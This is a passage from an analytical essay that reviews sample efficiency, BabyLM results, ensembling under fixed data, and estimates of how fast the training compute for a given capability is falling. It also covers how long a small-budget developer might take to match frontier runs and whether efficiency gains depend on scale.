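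Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, doubt that these models learn as children do, even when they learn grammar. A child hears each sentence once, whereas most of the models reviewed went through their training text three to ten times. Only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training text came from transcripts of conversations with children, and the 2025 Strict-Small winner used none. Training on more childlike text had mixed effects. Ordering the text from simple to complex, as a child might encounter it, didn't reliably help either. Ordering it based on the model's own predictions worked better, which gives some support to the idea that choosing what to learn from matters.

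Attempts to give models other things children have, such as sight and teachers, are at an early stage. In the track that adds pictures, nobody beat the organisers' models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 scored below them. Another track lets a larger model teach the small one. Its winner had Llama grade the small model's stories for coherence, readability and creativity, and scored 54.4 on the language tasks, against 54.1 for the organisers' version. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of teaching doesn't yet work as well as training on ordinary text.

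*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which describes one entry in the 2026 contest, reports that the contest kept its limits on words and passes. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track covering English, Dutch and Chinese.

### Buying sample efficiency with compute

BabyLM limits repetition, but other researchers have fixed the amount of text and let the computing grow, because they expect large companies to run short of good text before chips. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the supply of web text grows 3% while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. The paper tries to get the lowest possible pretraining loss from 200 million tokens of web text.

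Repeating the text and enlarging the network soon stopped working. The models began to memorise their training text, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues fixed this with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the parameters during training to discourage memorisation. Their largest models did best with about 30 times the usual weight decay. Loss then fell steadily as the network grew, towards a projected limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

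Next, they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Together, three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the projected limit for a single model of any size. The researchers estimated that, with unlimited computing, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match an ensemble of many large models. They extrapolated this figure from models of 1.4 billion parameters or fewer. In a more practical test, they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble that made repeated passes over 4 billion tokens did better than ordinary training on 73 billion.

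The savings in data required much more computation. A common rule for getting the most from a compute budget is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, which for 200 million tokens means a network of 10 million parameters. Kim and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model was 140 times larger and made eight passes over the data, so it took about 1,100 times as much computation to train. They could distill an ensemble of eight models into one, by training a single model on the ensemble's outputs, and keep 83% of the improvement. The single model takes less computation to run than the ensemble, but producing it still requires training the eight models first.

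Q Labs, a research group that studies learning from limited data, runs an open contest called Slowrun. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and can train on it for as long as they like. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, used a network of 1.8 billion parameters and made up to 960 passes over the text in total. They raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles and saved a copy of the model at the end of each one, which gave them many different models without training each from scratch. After a warm-up, they trained each new copy partly to match the predictions of the one before. Finally, they used text held back from training to decide how much weight to give each copy's predictions.

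The table compares q0 with an ensemble of eight separately trained models. The last column is the number of passes divided by the gain in data. This ratio shows how many times more computation each method needs than training a network of the same size once on enough fresh text to reach the same loss.

| Method | Passes over the text | Gain in data | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 256 | about 10× | about 26× |
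| q0 | about 56 | about 10× | about 6× |
| q0 | 256 | about 12× | about 21× |
| q0 | 960 | 12.9× | about 74× |

The real penalty for q0 is somewhat higher, because the calculation leaves out the computation needed to run the earlier copy during training. Still, q0 reached the ensemble's result with less than a quarter of the passes, so research on scarce data can save computation as well. But every row takes more computation than training on fresh text would, and the returns fall quickly. Going from 56 passes to 960 takes 17 times the computation and raises the gain in data by less than a third.

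If the largest gain held for the biggest models, which nobody has shown, it would reduce the difference between model and child from 240,000-fold to about 19,000-fold.

### The brain may make the same trade

A child's learning could take far more computation per word than a language model's training. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the brain performs about 4×10²³ FLOP in 13 years, or 4×10¹⁵ for every word the child hears. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, took about 3×10¹² FLOP per word to train. On these figures, the child needs about 100,000 times fewer words than Llama 3 but only about 90 times less computation.

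Much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with language, so the figure per word is too high. The total is also very uncertain. If the top of Carlsmith's main range is right, a 13-year-old's brain has done slightly more computation than it took to train Llama 3. A brain-like algorithm could therefore learn from far less data without using much less computation.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern (2024) speculates that very large networks would generalise as people do if developers trained them with high learning rates and strong penalties against memorisation. The brain has roughly a million synapses for every word a child hears, while Llama 3 had about one parameter for every 28 words. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with the proposal, since increasing the size of networks trained on the same text kept improving them once the penalty was strong enough. If this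 is how people learn from so little data, copying it would take far more operations per word.

### When less data would mean less money

Better sample efficiency makes training cheaper when the method learns more from each example without doing much more computation on it. A network of the same size that made one pass through half as much text would cost half as much to train. Byrnes hopes for a brain-like method of this kind. His *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* leaves open why the ratio of training compute to running compute is ten million times higher for language models than for brains. The difference in data may explain a good part of this gap. A brain learns by running for about 10⁹ seconds, whereas taking in 32 trillion tokens at the pace of human speech would take about 10¹³ seconds, which would account for a factor of ten thousand.

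Data efficiency and computational efficiency also go together in reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts are the data and every attempt uses computation. A method that needed only a tenth as many attempts of the same length would use about a tenth as much computation at this stage.

For ordinary text, though, small developers aren't short of data. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, $10 million at the 2025 rate pays for training a network of about 350 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. Free collections of web text such as FineWeb, the source of Slowrun's text, are larger than that. The developer would run out of money long before it ran out of text, so a method that saves text by using more computation would leave it worse off. Such methods help companies with enough chips to train on more good text than the companies have. A small developer would benefit mainly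 in a specialised field where little text exists, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment with mathematics.

### Tasks that leave no record

Some work leaves almost no usable data. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even a huge improvement in sample efficiency achieves nothing when there is no relevant data. Programming is unusual because the code is the work itself, and programmers have shared vast amounts of it on websites such as GitHub. For most jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of the steps people took. Reed writes that "there is no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of start-up investment). He compares training on descriptions and advice to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games.

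Developers can create practice tasks, but according to Mechanize, a company that sells them, one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix a single weakness in a model (cited by Reed). Simulations are also limited. A simulated market, for example, contains only the preferences its designers put into it, while real customers may not know what they want until someone offers it to them.

But people don't start with this data either. A novice investment negotiator learns by reading a little, watching others and then trying. An AGI could do the same if it kept learning on the job, which researchers call continual learning. Sample efficiency would be most valuable for tasks like this, because real attempts are slow and mistakes can be expensive.

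Reed considers this reply and asks how anyone could develop such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on, which evolution had. His question raises a serious difficulty for his main target, the idea that AI systems shut inside a data centre could quickly improve themselves at everything. It is less clearly an obstacle to inventing the method, because researchers can test whether a system quickly learns unfamiliar games, programming languages or laboratory tasks. These tests don't have to resemble an investment negotiation, though they couldn't show how well the system would do in one.

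Even with a good method, the system would need a source of practice. Companies with hundreds of millions of users have an advantage because they can observe far more attempts than a start-up can. A learner that needed only as much practice as an apprentice would reduce that advantage, because a single cooperative workplace might provide enough. Reed expects organisations with detailed records of real work to have more bargaining power than they realise, and some could choose to work with a small developer.

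## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

Small developers may not need a brain-like method, because the methods behind today's models need less compute every year to reach a given capability. If the yearly reduction is large and continues, a university will soon be able to afford to train a model as capable as one that only a big company can afford to train now. Researchers mostly agree that the reduction is large, but their estimates differ so much that the wait could be under two years or nearly ten.

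### Two ways of measuring

One way to measure this is to pick a level of capability, such as a test score, and find the models that reached it with the least training compute at each date. On a chart with compute in powers of ten, these models form a falling line, and its slope gives the annual reduction. For example, if the least compute used to reach the score was 10²⁴ FLOP in one year and 10²³ FLOP two years later, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

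Few models can be used for any one trend line, because many developers keep their training compute secret and a test stops being useful once every good model gets nearly full marks. A couple of odd models can therefore tilt the whole line. Anson Ho's 2026 review of these estimates, in Epoch AI's newsletter, mentions lines that imply savings of 30,000-fold a year and even about 240 million-fold (5¹²). Ho treats such results as outliers and trusts the median of many lines more.

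The choice of models can also push the estimate up. The first developer to reach a new level rarely tries to save compute, so some of the later saving comes from removing waste that the developer could have avoided at the start. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger one's outputs, has a similar effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of Google's language model BERT with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT. A small developer can use this saving only after somebody else has trained the stronger model.

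The other way of measuring fits a statistical model to all the data at once. A simple version is:

capability = a + b × (log₁₀ C + g × t)

Here C is training compute and t is the date in years. The number b is how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds, and g is the rate of progress. The values of a, b and g are the ones that best fit the data, and the annual gain is 10 to the power g.

For example, if ten times as much compute adds ten points to a model's score, and models with the same compute improve by five points a year, then a year of progress is worth 3.2 times as much compute (the square root of ten). If ten times as much compute added only five points, the same yearly improvement would be worth ten times as much compute, and if it added two and a half points, a hundred times as much. Halving the estimated effect of compute squares the annual gain, so a moderate error in that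 estimate causes a very large error in the result.

This approach uses more of the data, but the result depends on whether the equation is right. The simple version assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. If the developers with the largest runs also have the best methods, the fit attributes some of the effect of those methods to compute and underestimates the annual gain. If the small runs in the data come mostly from unusually efficient developers, it overestimates the gain. Parker Whitfill argued that this problem could bias the results in either direction, and that progress might be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's papers had estimated. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating.

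Post-training, the reinforcement learning and other steps that follow pretraining, is also hard to account for in either approach because developers publish too little about how much compute it takes. Both approaches also depend on tests, and developers can tune a model to do well on tests without making it equally good at real work. That would make progress look faster than it is. Ho thinks this should lower the estimates only slightly, since models that improve on tests tend to improve elsewhere.

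### From 1.7 times a year to sixty

The first well-known measurement was of image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, measured the compute needed to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, which won an image-labelling contest in 2012. Between 2012 and 2019, that compute fell by a factor of 44. It halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year.

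Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues applied the statistical approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023, measuring performance by how well each model predicted standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was five to 14 months, equivalent to a gain of between 5.3 and 1.8 times a year. The paper is the main source of the "threefold a year" figure that many forecasts assume.

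Predicting text is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and no single test of ability lasts long enough to replace it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one scale. Their formula for a model's score on a test is:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C now stands for the model's capability and D for the test's difficulty, while α describes how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can work out all the capabilities and difficulties together. Two models' capabilities can then be compared even if the models are years apart and have no test in common.

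The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models. It placed GPT-4 at 1.60 on the capability scale and GPT-4o mini, a much smaller OpenAI model released 16 months later, at 1.66. This suggests a large saving in compute, but its exact size isn't publicly known because OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4o mini's training compute. Using models with known or estimated compute, Ho and colleagues found larger efficiency gains than earlier research had, though the results were broadly consistent. The single scale hides some differences between developers. Anthropic's models did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test of identifying where a photograph was taken.

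Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, estimated that the compute needed to match a capability somebody has already reached falls by as much as 60 times a year. This estimate is the closest to a small developer's situation. It counts every shortcut that the first developer's success makes available, including distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. That makes it a weaker guide to how fast algorithms improve on their own, and a developer without access to those outputs could not count on a fall that fast.

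The estimates that Ho collected have uncertainty ranges running from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The tenfold best guess mentioned earlier comes from this review and has an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Ho says the guess might change from one day to the next. It is higher than most older estimates partly because it is meant to include post-training. Comparing gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 requires few assumptions and gives a lower rate of two to five times a year, which compounds to roughly 30-fold to 3,000-fold over the five years between the two models.

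### Testing old recipes against new ones

Both ways of measuring rely on models that developers trained for other reasons. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, instead ran an experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a language model and a public collection of text. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, such as an old recipe with new text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

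Over six years, better training text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better training recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so a developer who used both would need about 1/44 as much compute. That is a reduction by a factor of 1.9 each year, close to the rate for image recognition a decade earlier.

At tenfold a year, efficiency would have improved a millionfold in six years. Ho finds that hard to believe because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have recognisably similar designs, despite DeepSeek-V3's many refinements. Better data, including text written by stronger models, probably explains a good deal of the difference. Ho also points to improvements that save more compute in larger runs, which Patel and Han's small models could not have shown.

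The experiment has other limits that probably make its figure too low for the industry as a whole. It covers only public recipes and public text, and it leaves out post-training, where much of the recent progress has been. Patel and Han add that better recipes may have helped most by making very large runs possible, since they prevent failures that don't occur in small runs. Their result for text could instead be too high, because a small model has little capacity to spare for junk text and benefits more from careful filtering than a large one does.

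The public part matters most to a small developer because anyone can download these recipes and collections. The 1.9-fold gain therefore doesn't depend on secrets or on a stronger model's help. It is the best-controlled of the estimates and among the lowest.

### OpenAI's losses fall faster in 2026

All these estimates rely mainly on models from before 2026. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict text, and that most other techniques only put that intelligence to use.

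In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, by fitting two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months to November 2026 than in the three years before. Other ways of fitting the trend give a four- to tenfold speed-up, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

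If every tenfold increase in effective compute lowers loss by the same amount, then making loss fall seven times as fast means raising the annual efficiency multiplier to the seventh power, not multiplying it by seven. A multiplier of 1.5 would become 17, and a multiplier of 3 would become about 2,200. The second figure is not credible, so OpenAI's pretraining had probably been improving very slowly. This fits the observation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

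Some of the change may also come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, which affects the loss per token. But the new tokenization came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't explain a turn in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the whole shape of the curve was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen code to test on.

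If the acceleration is real, AI systems may have caused it by doing more of the research. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic, whose internal data METR examined in autumn 2026. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the findings to mean that extra AI labour has already about doubled the pace of progress. He considers this strong evidence against the view that research can't speed up unless the supply of chips does, though he still thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could slow progress later. Doubling the pace squares the annual gain, so a threefold gain would become ninefold. That would be a very large change for small developers, but a doubling is well short of the possible sevenfold acceleration at OpenAI.

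A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog of improvements. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, almost exactly when the curve turns. By this account, people had found the improvements at a normal rate, but the improvements all reached a finished model together.

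Larger runs could explain the months after that. Once its pretraining worked again, OpenAI had far more computing power available than its earlier runs had used, and gw suggests that it scaled up in several quick steps. Cotra and Denain's chart plots loss against release date, not compute, so it can't distinguish the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. A drop in loss from using more chips doesn't make training cheaper for a small developer, while a backlog of real improvements makes it cheaper only once. Only faster research would keep lowering the cost at the new pace.

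### Does Anthropic's curve agree?

Anthropic responded in December 2026 with its own curve, which bends much less than OpenAI's. 机器之心 lists the loss values, which were measured on different text, so the two companies' figures can't be compared directly. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By autumn it had reached 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released model. That is a fall of about 0.031 a year since April if the model dates from September, as 机器之心 reports, or 0.022 if it dates from Anthropic's announcement in November. Anthropic's best unreleased model was at 0.225 in November. Including it raises the rate since April to 0.043 a year, about double the rate before April.

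These rates are crude because they use only the first and last values of each period. But Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's unreleased model out of their fit, and on the same terms Anthropic's loss has fallen at most about one and a half times as fast as before. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR adds that part of the contrast may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's curve was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling. The weaker change at Anthropic favours the backlog explanation for the sharpest part of OpenAI's turn. If AI-assisted research had been the main cause, a similar turn should have appeared at Anthropic, where METR found evidence that AI was speeding up research.

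Broader measures of capability don't show the turn. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the combined scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and a similar index from METR both continued on their earlier trends. A model can also get higher test scores, without any change in its pretraining loss, by making better use of a long answer, for instance by reasoning through a problem in many steps. Three METR researchers hypothesize that OpenAI's models relied on that kind of progress before 2026 and on better pretraining afterwards, which would explain why the total pace stayed about the same.

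Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, 0.904, and o3's is almost identical. Yet on Anthropic's version of the capability index, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149, according to 机器之心. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Loss is therefore a poor substitute for the total compute behind a given capability, which is what matters to small developers.

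Comparing models on both capability and compute gives firmer but rougher evidence. Most of the 2026 Claude models took less than a fifth of the compute that Grok 4 took in 2025. If one of these from the middle of 2026 was at least as capable as Grok 4, which seems very likely, the compute needed for that capability fell at least fivefold in about a year. Two companies made these models with different methods, so some of the gap may reflect a difference in skill rather than a year's progress. Even so, Kaplan says that better algorithms have become the main source of growth in capability, and the evidence from 2026 fits a rate well above threefold a year better than one below threefold.

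### How long would a small budget take to catch up?

Suppose a large company reaches some capability with a very large run, and the compute needed for that capability then falls by the same factor every year. The time until a smaller budget is enough is:

years = log(compute of the large run ÷ compute the budget buys) ÷ log(annual gain)

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, would cost about $670 million at the 2025 rate. $1 million buys 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP, or 1/667 as much. With a threefold annual gain, the wait until $1 million is enough is log 667 ÷ log 3 = 2.82 ÷ 0.477 = 5.9 years. The table includes a twofold gain, which is the bottom of Ho's interval and close to the rate in Patel and Han's experiment.

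| Budget | Compute ratio | 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 67 | 6.1 years | 3.8 years | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |
| $1 million | 667 | 9.4 years | 5.9 years | 2.8 years | 1.6 years |
| $10,000 | 66,700 | 16 years | 10 years | 4.8 years | 2.7 years |

The table counts years from the date of a 10²⁷ FLOP training run, so it doesn't predict when anyone will train an AGI. If the first AGI takes a hundred times more compute, every entry grows by the time a hundredfold saving takes, which is 4.2 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, 2 years at tenfold and 1.1 years at sixtyfold. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, the ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, shortens the wait by the time a tenfold saving takes, which is 2.1 years at threefold and one year at tenfold.

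The price of chips affects the wait less than the annual gain in efficiency does. At the more cautious rental price of $3.99 an hour, each budget buys about a fifth as many operations, which adds about a year and a half to the wait if efficiency improves threefold a year, or eight months if it improves tenfold. The difference between a twofold and a tenfold annual gain changes the wait for the $1 million budget by more than six years.

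The formula's main assumption is that past rates will continue. If a tenfold gain in the first year were followed by threefold gains each year after that, the $1 million developer would wait 4.8 years instead of 2.8. One reason to expect a slowdown is that so much of the gain has come from better text. Patel and Han point out that there is a limit to how much developers can gain by filtering a fixed amount of text, and their experiment didn't test whether text written by AI can extend the supply. AI-assisted research could instead speed up the gains. If it doubled the pace for everyone, all the waits in the table would halve.

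Small training runs also may not gain as much as large ones. The estimates mostly describe the industry while its runs were growing, and some improvements save much less compute at $1 million than at $600 million. The developer also needs access to the new methods and data, which large companies increasingly keep to themselves. The budgets cover only a single final run that works the first time, without any earlier experiments.

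GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and three-quarter years ago, and took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match it had fallen threefold a year since then, a developer could now do so for about $220,000. At tenfold a year the price would be about $2,400, and at sixtyfold it would be $3. The $3 run would use only about four times as much compute as those in the BabyLM contest, whose models still can't reliably learn a task from a few examples. The sixtyfold rate therefore can't have lasted for the whole period since GPT-4, though it may describe how quickly followers copy a new capability at first.

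## Do efficiency gains help small training runs as much as large ones?

All these projections assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a $10,000 run as in one that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some improvements do, but others help large runs more, and a few help small ones more. If most improvements help large runs more, small developers will catch up later than projected.

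### Parallel lines and steeper lines

On a chart with training compute along the bottom, in powers of ten, and capability up the side, models trained with the same method but different amounts of compute form a rising line. A better method has a higher line. If the two lines are parallel, the better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, so the improvement is scale-independent. If the higher line is also steeper, the proportion saved grows with the size of the run, so the improvement is scale-dependent.

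Researchers usually draw these lines for pretraining loss, which falls as compute rises:

loss − floor = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute. The floor is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the height of the line and α its steepness. If a new method has a larger exponent, α′, than the old method's α, its compute-equivalent gain is multiplied by 10^(α′/α − 1) with every tenfold increase in compute. If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every level of compute.

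Most estimates of annual algorithmic progress assume that efficiency gains reduce the compute needed by the same factor in small training runs as in large ones. Ho and colleagues made this assumption in their main estimate, which used a scale combining 38 tests, and left the possibility that gains vary with the size of the run for future work.

### Putting old parts back into a new network

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual improvements behind the familiar estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.8 a year, or 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They first ran ablations, in which they replaced a single part of a modern network with its older version and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

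The test network was a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token can draw directly on all earlier tokens in the text. Before 2017 the leading design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads one token at a time and keeps a compressed memory of what it has read.

No single change made a big difference. The modern way of marking each token's position in the text improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44, a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) by 1.67, and a better arrangement of the steps that keep signals inside the network at a steady size by 1.87. Newer learning-rate schedules saved less than 5%.

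Together, the changes helped even less than these figures suggest. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 gives 3.55x, but reversing all four at once showed a combined gain of only 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would do worse than in its own car because the other parts no longer suit it.

Going all the way from an LSTM to a modern Transformer saved little compute in training runs of around 10¹⁵ FLOP. The first version of the paper gives a factor of 6.3, and the November 2026 revision gives 7.9. Other researchers' results suggest that the improvements Gundlach and colleagues couldn't test add less than another factor of ten. The total gain for very small runs would then be less than a hundredfold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain the team was trying to explain.

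### A gain that grows with the run

They propose that a few improvements became far more valuable as training runs grew. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and fitted a line to each architecture's results. At about 3×10¹⁶ FLOP, the Transformer was already 26 times as compute-efficient as the LSTM. The Transformer's scaling exponent was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067, so each further tenfold increase in compute multiplies this advantage by about 2.4. The changes made to Transformers since 2017 hardly affected the slope.

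A second improvement whose benefit depends on scale was a better way to divide compute between network size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any increase in compute into larger networks. Researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that the amount of text should grow just as fast as the network. The two approaches are about equally efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the second is roughly ten times as efficient in very large runs.

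The first version of the paper, like the ICML conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues, gives a 6,930-fold gain by 2023. It attributes close to 90% of that gain to scale-dependent improvements, measured on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold gain counts equally. The revised version lowers the total to 3,360-fold, for a training run of about 1.3×10²² FLOP. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352 in that total, or 72% on the same scale. The main finding holds with either total, because both are hundreds of times larger than the gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP.

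The first version also continued the calculation to 2025, when the total efficiency gain reached a factor of 21,400 for a training run of nearly 10²³ FLOP. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares this with the gain for a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout. That developer would have gained only a factor of 155 since 2017, with efficiency doubling every 13 months instead of every seven, and nearly all of the improvement would have come from the switch to Transformers.

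This does little harm to small developers, because "small" here means far less compute than any budget considered so far would buy. At the 2025 rate, 10¹⁵ FLOP costs less than a tenth of a cent and 10¹⁸ FLOP costs 67 cents. A student with $10,000 can buy 1.5×10²² FLOP, slightly more than the run for which the revised paper reports a calculated gain of 3,360 times. Any developer with a few thousand dollars already gets most of the benefit of the Transformer.

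Gundlach and colleagues point out that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. If researchers compare ever-larger Transformers with LSTMs, efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year even if nobody invents anything, but the same models show no growth when compared with other Transformers. Some of the progress in past estimates may therefore reflect growing budgets. A developer who already uses Transformers and whose budget stays the same can't expect further gains of that kind.

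### Mixtures of experts

Mixture-of-experts models, a newer design, show the same pattern at sizes closer to small developers' budgets. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits its largest layers into many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can store much more knowledge without doing more computation per token. Gundlach and colleagues credited this design with a constant efficiency gain of at most a factor of two, but Forethought cites studies that found larger gains, which also grow with compute.

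In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. They used runs of up to 3×10²⁰ FLOP to derive a formula, which predicted that a well-designed mixture of experts would be over seven times as efficient as a dense model at 10²² FLOP. They then tested the prediction by training one model of each kind on a trillion tokens. The mixture of experts, which used only 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters while using less than a seventh of the compute.

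At six operations per active parameter for each token, training cost about $3,400 for the mixture of experts and $24,000 for the dense model at the 2025 rate. So an improvement that depends on scale can still bring a result within a student's budget. The compute figure leaves out the difficulty of holding all 17.5 billion parameters in memory and moving data quickly between chips, which favours groups with good hardware and experienced engineers.

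Estimates differ on how fast the advantage grows. Tian and colleagues' formula implies that it rises by about 25% with each tenfold increase in compute. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) estimates a gain of 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and more than 40 times above 10²⁵, or about 15% per tenfold increase. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which also describes Ant Group's models, the gain rises from about 3 times at 10²¹ FLOP to just over 3.5 times at 10²⁴, or 5% per tenfold increase. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows much faster, more than doubling with each tenfold increase.

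### Improvements that fade with size

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide past advances into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any size. From published results, they estimate that the compute-dependent advances had much larger effects. The Transformer raised efficiency by a factor of 20 to 50 and mixtures of experts by a factor of 7 to 11, while typical compute-independent advances each raised it by a factor of about 1.7. Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, suggests in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total effect.

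They also tested several changes in two small networks. A figure below 1 in the table means that the change made training less efficient. The first two changes simplify attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to relate tokens to each other.

| Change | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
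| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The previous two with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The compute-dependent changes harmed the smaller network but did almost no harm to the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. In fact, the larger network ended with a lower loss with either change than without it, which should mean gains of at least 1, so the figures for these changes in the last column are probably too low. But the supposedly compute-independent changes lost about half of their combined gain when the network doubled in size, so they seem to help small runs more. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, though, and the researchers stopped training after 50,000 steps, whereas a full run of the larger network takes about 600,000. Stopping that early would make changes that mostly speed up the early stages look better than they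 are.

A new optimizer's advantage can appear to change with network size because of how the training settings were chosen. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the best new optimizers were 1.4 times as efficient as the standard one in networks of 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found a steady advantage of 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they adjusted the settings correctly as the network grew. When they adjusted them incorrectly, the advantage quickly vanished. They calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, so slightly poor settings are enough to create or hide a trend with size.

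Better training text is the most important improvement that may favour small runs. It produced the twelvefold gain in the small models that Patel and Han trained. The collection they used for 2019 had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest collections start from crawls of the whole web and keep the pages that a trained classifier predicts will improve a model. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has room for only the most valuable text, while a large one can take in anything that might be useful.

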